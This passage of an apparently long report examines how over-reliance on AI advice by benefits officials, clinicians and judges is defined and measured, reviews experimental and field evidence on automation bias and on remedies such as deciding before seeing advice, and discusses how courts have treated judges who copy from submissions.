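Some over-reliance may be hidden among those agreements. In the five claims that both got wrong, the official may have made an honest mistake after reading the whole file. Or the official may have had a doubt, seen that the computer agreed with the initial view, and stopped looking. The second is a form of automation bias, but the scheme can't detect it.

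The initial view may also depend on the computer. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing an AI's advice. They noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence people's initial guesses, so they added the order of the cases to their analysis. An official who has used a program for years might also have learned its patterns. The official's initial view would then match the recommendation, and the scheme would record no reliance.

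### One name for several numbers

Schemmer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that research on appropriate reliance lacked a common definition, and it still lacks one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the 2026 review that supplied the accuracy definition of over-reliance, examined 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten used the four-case scheme. Another ten used the accuracy definition, which the review calls the traditional view and which ignores the person's initial decision. The other two looked at whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

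The same conduct can get opposite labels under these approaches. Suppose an official starts with the wrong answer and switches to the computer's correct one. This is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and correct AI reliance under the four-case scheme, but it is "beneficial over-reliance" under the approach based on the technology's influence.

Even researchers who agree on what over-reliance is may divide by different totals. Take the official who stuck to the initial view in 20 of the 40 disagreements and was right in ten. This official switched from a right answer to a wrong one in five claims, and in five more agreed with the computer when both were wrong. The official's rate of over-reliance could be any of these:

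- 50 percent under the traditional view, because the official ended up with the computer's answer in ten of the 20 claims it got wrong;
- 33 percent under the definition in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which leaves out the initial agreements, so that the official followed five of 15 wrong recommendations;
- 12.5 percent under the formula in the 2026 review, which divides the same five claims by all 40 disagreements.

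If a law capped over-reliance at 20 percent without giving a formula, this official would break it under two of the calculations and comply under the third.

### Hindsight and foresight

All of these measures judge a decision by whether the advice later proved correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that nobody can tell whether the reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. Also, a patient who consults the best doctor in the world has not chosen badly just because the treatment fails.

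Their other objection is that the outcome test depends partly on chance. Suppose two loan applicants have exactly the same details, and the computer predicts that neither will default. One repays and the other defaults. By the outcome test, the lender was right to follow the computer in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing distinguished the applicants at the time. Risk scores in criminal courts have the same problem. A judge who releases a defendant with a low score has not necessarily relied on it too much if the defendant then misses a court date, because some low-risk defendants will miss court even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

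People may be able to do little about bad advice from a computer. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two most likely answers to each question. On questions where the model had low confidence, 77 percent of them adopted its suggestion when it was correct and 61 percent when it was wrong. Under the outcome test, the 61 percent would count as over-reliance. But participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those who adopted it. Most of those who rejected it didn't know the answer either, so telling participants to resist the computer would not have helped much.

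A good score for reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that names the right object in a picture only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations are so clear that anyone can tell when it is right. Two people use it. Working alone, Avery is 80 percent accurate and Blake is 50 percent accurate. Both follow the AI when it is right and work out the answer themselves when it is wrong, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. Yet Avery gets 82 percent of the answers right and Blake gets 55 percent.

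Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which measures whether the person followed the computer when it could be expected to do better than the person. If a person is usually 60 percent accurate and the computer 99.999 percent, a person who is unsure should follow the computer, and that choice is still right in the rare case when the computer turns out to be wrong. The test depends on what the person could have known, as a duty of reasonable care usually does.

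It is hard to decide what information the expectation should rest on. If the benefits official knows only that the computer is right in 80 percent of claims and the official in 70 percent, the best strategy is to follow the computer every time. A standard that grades the official's strategy would then favor rubber-stamping, which many of the legal formulas are meant to catch. The official can do better only by knowing more about particular kinds of claim. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. An official might also learn that the computer rarely recommends paying an invalid claim, and so accept its approvals and examine only its refusals.

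### Reliance as a probability

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this idea into a formal definition. They treat the person as choosing between two recommendations, the computer's and the one the person would have made unaided. The person's reliance level, γ, is the probability of choosing the computer's recommendation when the two differ:

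γ = Pr(final decision = computer's recommendation | computer's recommendation ≠ person's own)

The appropriate level of reliance, γʳ, is the one that a hypothetical, perfectly rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. This decision-maker doesn't know the right answer in any case but knows how likely the computer and the human are to be right, given the details. A real person over-relies if γ is higher than γʳ and under-relies if it is lower.

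An official can follow the computer the right number of times but on the wrong claims. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

- R₀, the score from always following the computer or always following the human, whichever is better;
- R, the rational decision-maker's score from choosing case by case;
- Rᵐ, the best score that anyone could reach while following the computer as often as the real person does;
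- B, the real person's score.

They then define two losses:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the computer too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from failing to tell cases where the computer does better from cases where the human does. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a fraction of the most that choosing case by case could add.

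Suppose that 20 of the 40 disagreements concern back injuries, where the computer is always right, and 20 concern mental illness, where the official is right in 15. A rational official would follow the computer on back injuries and reject its advice on mental illness, so γʳ is 50 percent. Including the 55 claims that both get right, this official would decide 90 correctly, so R is 90. Always following the computer would give 80 correct decisions, so R₀ is 80.

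| What the official does in the 40 disagreements | γ | Correct claims (B) | Rᵐ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the computer | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps the initial view in 20, and is right in ten of them | 50% | 80 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps the initial view only on mental illness | 50% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these officials each get 80 claims right, ten fewer than they could have, but for different reasons. The one who always follows the computer should rely on it less. The other already follows it as often as a rational person would, but needs help recognising which claims it gets wrong. A legal limit on how often officials follow the computer would address only the first official's problem.

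A test that grades outcomes would count ten errors of reliance even for the official who gets 90 claims right, though no better strategy was available. The official rejected five correct recommendations on mental illness and, in five other claims, accepted a wrong recommendation that matched their initial view.

Guo and colleagues applied their formulas to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others. People answered four-choice questions from the admission test for American law schools, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They saw either no explanation of the advice or one of three kinds. Bansal's team had suspected that the explanations failed to improve decisions because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than the rational level in all four conditions, but that this reduced their performance very little.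 Most of the loss in performance came from choosing poorly which questions to follow it on.

If officials behave the same way, a cap on reliance would leave most of the problem unaddressed. A second reanalysis, of an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, supports the same conclusion. People who made their own prediction first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow the computer.

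The formulas also require someone to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. The worked example counts all wrong decisions equally. A legislature might instead consider wrongly refusing a disabled person three times as bad as wrongly paying someone who is not entitled. An official should then refuse a claim only if the chance that it is valid is below 25 percent. If the computer recommends refusing a claim that has a 30 percent chance of being valid, the official should override it, even though the recommendation is probably correct. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends partly on a value judgment, which cannot be settled by experiment.

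Finally, rubber-stamping is the clearest case of excessive reliance in law, but it is one of the hardest to express under this definition. Guo and colleagues assume that the person forms a view of the case and also consults the computer's advice, and they warn that people who just adopt the advice make the measurement inaccurate. An official who signs without opening the file has formed no view that the advice could contradict. A researcher could estimate what that official would have decided alone, but the official's conduct would provide no evidence of it.

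### What a legal threshold would need

A numerical limit based on these measures would need known correct answers, a record of each official's initial view and a large number of cases, and few legal decisions provide all three.

| Decision | Is there a correct answer to check against? | Is the initial view on record? | Are there enough similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefit under detailed rules | Often, if an independent reviewer decides the claim again | Only if the agency asks for it | Yes, in a large agency |
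| Release before trial | Only for defendants whom the judge releases | Only if the court asks for it | Perhaps, in a busy court |
| Length of a prison sentence | No | Only if the court asks for it | Rarely |
| Judgment drafted with AI | Sometimes on the result, but not on the wording | Only if the judge writes it down first | Rarely |

Too much reliance comes closest to being measurable in benefits claims, where a decision can be checked against a regulation. The VA's inspector general did this when it found that a veteran's rating should have been 10 percent instead of 100. Even then, the reviewer must decide without seeing the computer's recommendation, or the reviewer may over-rely on it too. In bail cases, a defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether a score that led the judge to refuse release was wrong. In sentencing, no later event could prove the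 sentence correct. Reoffending might show that a prediction was poor, but not how many years the offence deserved.

Prison sentences also don't fit a choice between accepting advice and rejecting it, because a judge can move partway toward the advice. Suppose a judge first settles on 24 months, sees a computer's suggestion of 36 and imposes 30. Researchers can divide the six months the judge moved by the 12 months between the first figure and the advice, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. This is probably as close as anyone has come to measuring the weight that some of the legal formulas refer to. But researchers can calculate it only if the judge's first figure is on record, and it doesn't show whether moving halfway was too much.

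Reliance on AI-written text is even harder to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that researchers have tested their measures mostly on tasks with a fixed correct answer, which generated text often lacks. A judge may keep one paragraph of a draft, rewrite another and delete a third. An agreement rate can't easily describe that, and someone would still have to decide whether the paragraph the judge kept was right.

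In 20 of the 22 experiments that the review examined, participants made at least some decisions before they saw the advice, which gave researchers a record of their initial views. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that asking for an initial decision may make people stick to it. An agency that added the step to measure reliance would therefore also change how its officials decide.

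Measuring this rate takes many cases because only those in which the official was right and the computer wrong are informative. In the benefits example, 15 of the 100 claims were of this kind, and the official gave in to the computer in five of them, or 33 percent. With so few cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 58 percent. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, an agency would need about 85 such cases, or roughly 570 claims from the same official, all with known answers. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each decide 20 cases, for a total of 4,000 observations.

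Real files create a further problem because no two are the same. The worked example sorts claims into back injuries and mental illness, but an analyst could sort them by age, medical history or the quality of the evidence. If each file is its own category, the rational decision-maker appears to know every answer, but if the categories are too broad, this imaginary person misses details that a good official would notice. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating upper and lower bounds for the best possible score. A court would have to accept somebody's choice of categories before it could say how much reliance was appropriate.

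Lawmakers could not safely take a threshold from the existing experiments either. According to the review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI. The tasks included identifying birds and judging hotel reviews. Most experiments measured reliance in a single encounter, so they don't show how it changes as people get used to a system. Nobody knows whether a rate of over-reliance that is normal in those settings would be normal, or acceptable, for an experienced judge.

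With enough data, an agency could use these measures to compare offices or to find officials who need training. But a claimant who goes to court is usually challenging one refusal. Even if the official defers to a third of the computer's wrong recommendations, the court can't tell from that rate whether the official did so in this claim or reached the same answer independently.

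## Can people keep their own judgment once a computer has advised them?

Under a limit on reliance, an official is expected to read a recommendation, use what is helpful and still decide independently. Psychologists tested whether people can do this long before language models existed, mostly in flight simulators. Researchers have since run trials with doctors, benefits caseworkers and judges. In several of these trials, the same group both accepted bad advice from a computer and rejected good advice.

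### How advice changes a judgment

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Those who rolled a three gave 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled a nine gave 7.8.

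A risk score is evidence, as the dice in the shoplifting case obviously were not, so a judge has a good reason to adjust a decision towards it. But the judge can't tell how much of the adjustment came from that reason and how much from having seen a number. If a program suggests a disability rating of 30 percent and an official who would have chosen 50 settles on 40, the official may sincerely believe that the choice was based on the medical report.

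People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An official who checks an accurate program is also looking for something rare, and the job gets harder as the program improves. If the program is wrong in one claim out of 100 and each file takes half an hour to read, an official who reads every file will work about 50 hours for each error, and may then overlook it.

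People find it even harder to keep their own judgment when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to watch an automated engine monitor for failures while flying a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. These people caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had nothing else to do caught nearly all of them. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. By that account, an official who has stopped checking a reliable program may have moved their attention to work that seems to need it more, rather than become lazy or credulous.

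Unlike anchoring, fear of blame may be something the official is quite aware of. An official who overrides the program and turns out to be wrong has to explain why, while one who followed it can point to the program. Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient made judges substantially more lenient in borderline cases, beyond the effect of the risk score itself. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime. Although an agency can't order its staff to stop anchoring, it can change the incentive to follow the program by changing how it treats overrides.

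### What professionals do with wrong advice

Psychologists divide the errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it, and in a commission error, a person follows the computer against other evidence. In the classic experiment on both, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit and told them, correctly, that the gauges were always right. Students with only the gauges responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events. Students who also had a computerised aid responded correctly to 59 percent of those events when the aid did not flag them. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, these students took it 65 percent of the time.

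Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
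|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists worked without real patients or a real AI, and users would probably lose trust in a product that was wrong this often. But these were specialists doing the task they had trained for, and even the most experienced were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

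In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers, whose work is closer to the benefits official's. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The caseworkers came from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and help people apply for food stamps. Each was given 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one worked without a chatbot, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions, from 53 percent for some caseworkers to 100 percent for others.

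Overall, caseworkers scored 49 percent alone and 70 percent with a chatbot's suggestions. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, from 38 percent among unaided caseworkers on the same questions. The drop was largest on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. On those, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds.

They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was came to 0.04, close to zero. They said they followed about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Someone who follows 70 percent of suggestions whichever chatbot they have relies too much on one that is right half the time and too little on one that is always right.

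The trial probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas an official with doubts can check the regulations. But more than a third of the participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading closely. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because overworked caseworkers are often distracted on the job too.

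Officials might resist a computer's advice better if they had already committed to an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

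In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept the correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. Their choice depended heavily on how they judged the citations. They kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no cited source supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated the sources, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more favorably. Still, a careful official would look for citations, and here they seem to have helped persuade some physicians to accept wrong answers.

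The physicians were too stubborn as well as too trusting. In 171 cases they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and in 61 of those they did not adopt its answer. The study's counts imply that a physician who copied the AI every time would have scored about 87.5 percent, five points better than the physicians who used their judgment.

### Ignoring good advice

In the classic experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had also watched it outperform a human. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that people often discount advice far from their own first estimate, and that people who overrate their ability under-use an accurate AI.

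Judges who are given risk scores seem to keep their own judgment. In Virginia, a scoring tool introduced in 2003 recommends alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges often departed from the recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges gave some defendants more lenient sentences than the tool implied because of characteristics such as age and employment, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than it implied. The tool's influence also shrank over the years, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing over their judgment.

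The recommendations still had some effect. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11 percent more likely for fraud and 6 percent more likely for larceny.

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and has made release without money bail the default for defendants who score low or moderate. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Overrides are meant to protect people from a crude formula, but Kentucky judges used them in ways that left Black defendants worse off.

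The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of first bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). The judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, in a random selection of cases. In the others, the judge did not see the recommendation, but the researchers could calculate it. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of all cases, and agreement was only 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge could see the recommendation.

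So in most of the cases where the judge's decision matched the recommendation, the judge would have made the same decision without it. An outsider who saw only the agreement rate of about 70 percent could easily have concluded that the tool was controlling the decisions. Seeing the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate either. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have committed a crime if released, so in this court the judge was often right to ignore it.

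Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly. Both groups were using their own judgment, so a rule that rewarded independence would treat them alike.

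Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on these tools, and that this should calm fears of automation bias. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies expect of them. These conclusions are more compatible than they sound, because judges can override a tool often and still oversee it poorly. The field studies are good evidence that judges do not simply follow risk scores, but much weaker evidence that they override the right ones.

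They may also be a poor guide to newer tools. A risk score is just a number, and the judge who receives it can also see the defendant, hear the lawyers and consider punishment as well as prediction. A language model gives reasons in fluent prose. Many people suspect that this makes it more persuasive, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

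In trials with language models, people often neglected the models' advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. In the food-stamp trial, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got 35 percent of the hard questions wrong. Once the chatbot was already good, making it more accurate did little to help caseworkers, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "underreliance plateau". Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation that included a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline.

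*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI usually helped when the person was the stronger of the two, but adding a person usually hurt when the AI was stronger. Most of these experiments used older systems, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial showed the same pattern.

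The most encouraging evidence that people can keep their own judgment comes from Colorado's unemployment insurance office. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight adjudicators a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators used the AI's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time, discarded it 1 percent of the time, and edited it the rest of the time. Reviewers who did not know where each draft came from preferred the edited versions to the AI's own. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance.

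These adjudicators worked under good conditions. They had no backlog, they knew researchers were studying them, and they were drafting questions rather than deciding whether to pay anyone. Drafting with the tool was only four seconds faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and reviewers did not prefer the results to questions adjudicators had written alone. If careful editing takes as long as writing from scratch, an agency that bought the tool to clear a backlog will feel some pressure to discourage careful editing.

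### How good is judgment without a computer?

A limit on reliance protects the official's own judgment, so the limit's value depends on how good that judgment is. In benefits decisions, it can be poor. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 percent of food-stamp denials are incorrect and that federal workers' compensation decisions have error rates of 20 to 40 percent.

Judges disagree with one another a good deal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum courts that found extreme variation among judges assigned cases at random. They also describe a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. An algorithm trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at preventing crime than the judges did, presumably because it had learned their habits without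 their day-to-day inconsistency.

Judges may also overestimate how many factors they consider. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule that used only two factors best explained the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A judge may therefore sincerely promise to treat a risk score as one factor among many, even though few people seem to decide that way.

Fatigue may well affect judges, but the most famous study of it can't show by how much. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, studied more than 1,000 parole rulings in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and recovered after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to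 come last and were less likely to succeed. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, showed by simulation that judges could produce much of the pattern by avoiding starting long cases just before a break.

Researchers have given language models some of the same tests as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A legally irrelevant, sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a different experiment in which the judges had ignored sympathy but had also paid little attention to the law.

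Whether these results favour the model depends on what judges should do. Posner and Saran suggested in their first paper that the model might be naive because it followed the official story that judges only apply the law. Some people want a judge to notice when the rule produces a cruel result. Cuéllar took this view when he defended the weight people give to one person's story.

The evidence on sentencing has a different weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is useful evidence of consistency, but by this measure anyone who always guessed the average would score perfectly, and a judge who departed from it for a good reason would score worse. The Dane County trial shows that the computer can also be worse than the person it advises.

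More independence will not always produce better decisions, and a legislature may have to choose between the two. This does not give an official permission to sign without reading.

### Do the remedies work?

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is the remedy with the most direct support. In two experiments with mock criminal cases, wrong advice from a supposed AI reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment than after. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of rearrest predictions also supported deciding first, but with more qualifications.

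Deciding first seems to matter less when the advice is mostly good. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first reached 85 percent accuracy, those who gave their own opinion first reached 82 percent, and those with ordinary resources reached 75 percent. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), neither arrangement was better than the AI alone. Being swayed by the advice does little harm if the advice is right, so deciding first protects against a bad program but may slightly reduce accuracy with a good one.

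Explanations of a program's reasoning, which are meant to help officials spot its flaws, have mostly disappointed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice, and some also saw an analysis written by a language model. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether they read it step by step or all at once.

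An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the answer quick to check. The same medical review reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers word-for-word quotations from the policy manual. But in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians deferred to wrong answers most often when the answers seemed to have a source. Quotations could mislead caseworkers in a similar way, because even an accurate one may be about a different situation.

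There is less evidence for forced delays. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of slowing people down: making them wait for the advice, making them ask for it, and making them decide before it appeared. The main comparison pooled the three designs and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but it doesn't show that waiting works by itself. Participants also disliked the designs that worked best. In the food-stamp trial, the chatbot's text appeared gradually, as if someone were typing, and caseworkers skipped this on only 13 percent of questions. Wrong suggestions still did a lot of damage despite the delay.

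Training seems to improve people's choice of tasks more than their resistance to bad advice. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, with training in how to use it. A second group received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to catch.

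Courts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, 6.3 percent more at the typical level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is reassuring, but appeals are a rough measure of quality, since some litigants can't afford to appeal or don't realise that anything went wrong. The researchers did not test how often judges accepted a wrong answer from JudgeGPT. They did show that training can steer judges towards uses where a wrong answer is easier to notice, which may be more achievable than teaching them to weigh answers correctly.

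Accountability can help people keep their own judgment, depending on what they have to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulator that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors than the others. The VA's raters, by contrast, had to answer to a supervisor for each override. An agency that wants independent judgment would also have to ask for reasons in a sample of cases where the rater agreed with the computer.

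### Duties that officials can carry out

"Decide first, then look" requires an action that even an official prone to anchoring can carry out on a busy day. The software can withhold its recommendation until the official has entered a decision. The official then has their own view to compare with the computer's, but they may not keep it. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' trial had first committed to an answer, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers they had given in cases where the AI was wrong. An official who is short of time can also glance at the file, enter "refuse" and wait for the recommendation.

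The duty also takes time, because the official has to read the file as if there were no program. If an agency tried to save time by asking for a first decision only when the program recommends refusal, since wrongful refusals do the most harm, officials would soon work out what the program had recommended from the fact that they were asked. Asking in a random sample of claims avoids this, but leaves the other claims unprotected.

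Officials can also manage narrow checks, such as confirming that the medical report cited in the recommendation belongs to the claimant and supports the stated diagnosis. A general duty to stay alert for mistakes is much less realistic when the program is usually right, because it depends on the kind of attention that failed in the simulators.

Most people probably cannot follow an instruction to give a recommendation only its due weight. The benefits official would have to know how reliable the program is on this kind of claim, notice how far the recommendation has shifted their view, and correct for the difference. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could not judge their chatbot's reliability even after 45 questions. Regular feedback might help, but a benefits official seldom gets any, since a claimant who is wrongly refused and does not appeal looks the same in the files as one who was rightly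 refused. Noticing one's own anchoring is harder still, and no remedy tested so far reliably teaches people to do it.

Having officials decide before seeing the computer's recommendation works only if they can see the case before the computer has worked on it. An official who reads only the program's summary has already accepted its advice about which facts matter, even if the recommendation comes later. To form an independent view, the official would have to read the original documents, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

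## When does a judge's use of AI stop being assistance?

Judges relied on other people's work long before they had computers. Law clerks, usually young lawyers who assist a judge for a year or two, research the law and often draft opinions. The lawyers on each side file written arguments, and some judges copy from them. Appeal courts have had to decide how much a judge can rely on such work and still be the person deciding the case, so they already have tests for something close to over-reliance. Since 2024, courts in Colombia, South Africa and India have faced the same problem with AI and have handled it differently.

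### Copying from one side

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth in a British Columbia hospital. The trial judge found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million. According to Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever*, the judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's submissions. An appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but in 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed.

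Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin's reasoning that copying alone is not enough to set a judgment aside. The copying must be bad enough for a reasonable person to think that the judge "did not put her mind to the issues" or failed to reach an independent and impartial decision. Courts presume that judges did their job, and anyone who says otherwise needs strong evidence. The judge's failure to credit the family's lawyers didn't matter, because naming a source doesn't show that a judge thought about its content.

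The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013) explains why the Court did not set this whole judgment aside. The judge had rejected some of the family's key arguments, which showed he had considered them. The Court still overturned most of his findings, leaving one doctor liable for failing to explain the risks of the birth. It treated his errors as ordinary mistakes of fact and law, not as signs that someone else had decided the case.

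American law is similarly tolerant. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge announced that a woman had won her sex discrimination case over a city job, then asked her lawyers to propose the detailed findings. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's statement that the regional appeal court had often condemned this practice and had examined the findings more closely because of it. The Supreme Court held that the practice did not justify stricter review. The city had been able to respond to the proposals, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from them, so the justices saw no reason to doubt that the conclusions were his own.

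A court could easily apply the Canadian test to a judgment drafted with AI, but the kind of evidence that saved the Cojocaru judgment would be much weaker. A party's submissions favour one side, so a judge who rejects part of them has probably thought about them. An AI draft may already accept some of each side's arguments and reject others, so it would look balanced even if the judge signed it without reading it.

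The parties in the copying cases also knew what the judge was copying from. The hospital's lawyers had seen the family's submissions and had a chance to answer them. Neither side normally sees an AI draft, so neither can argue against it before the judge adopts it.

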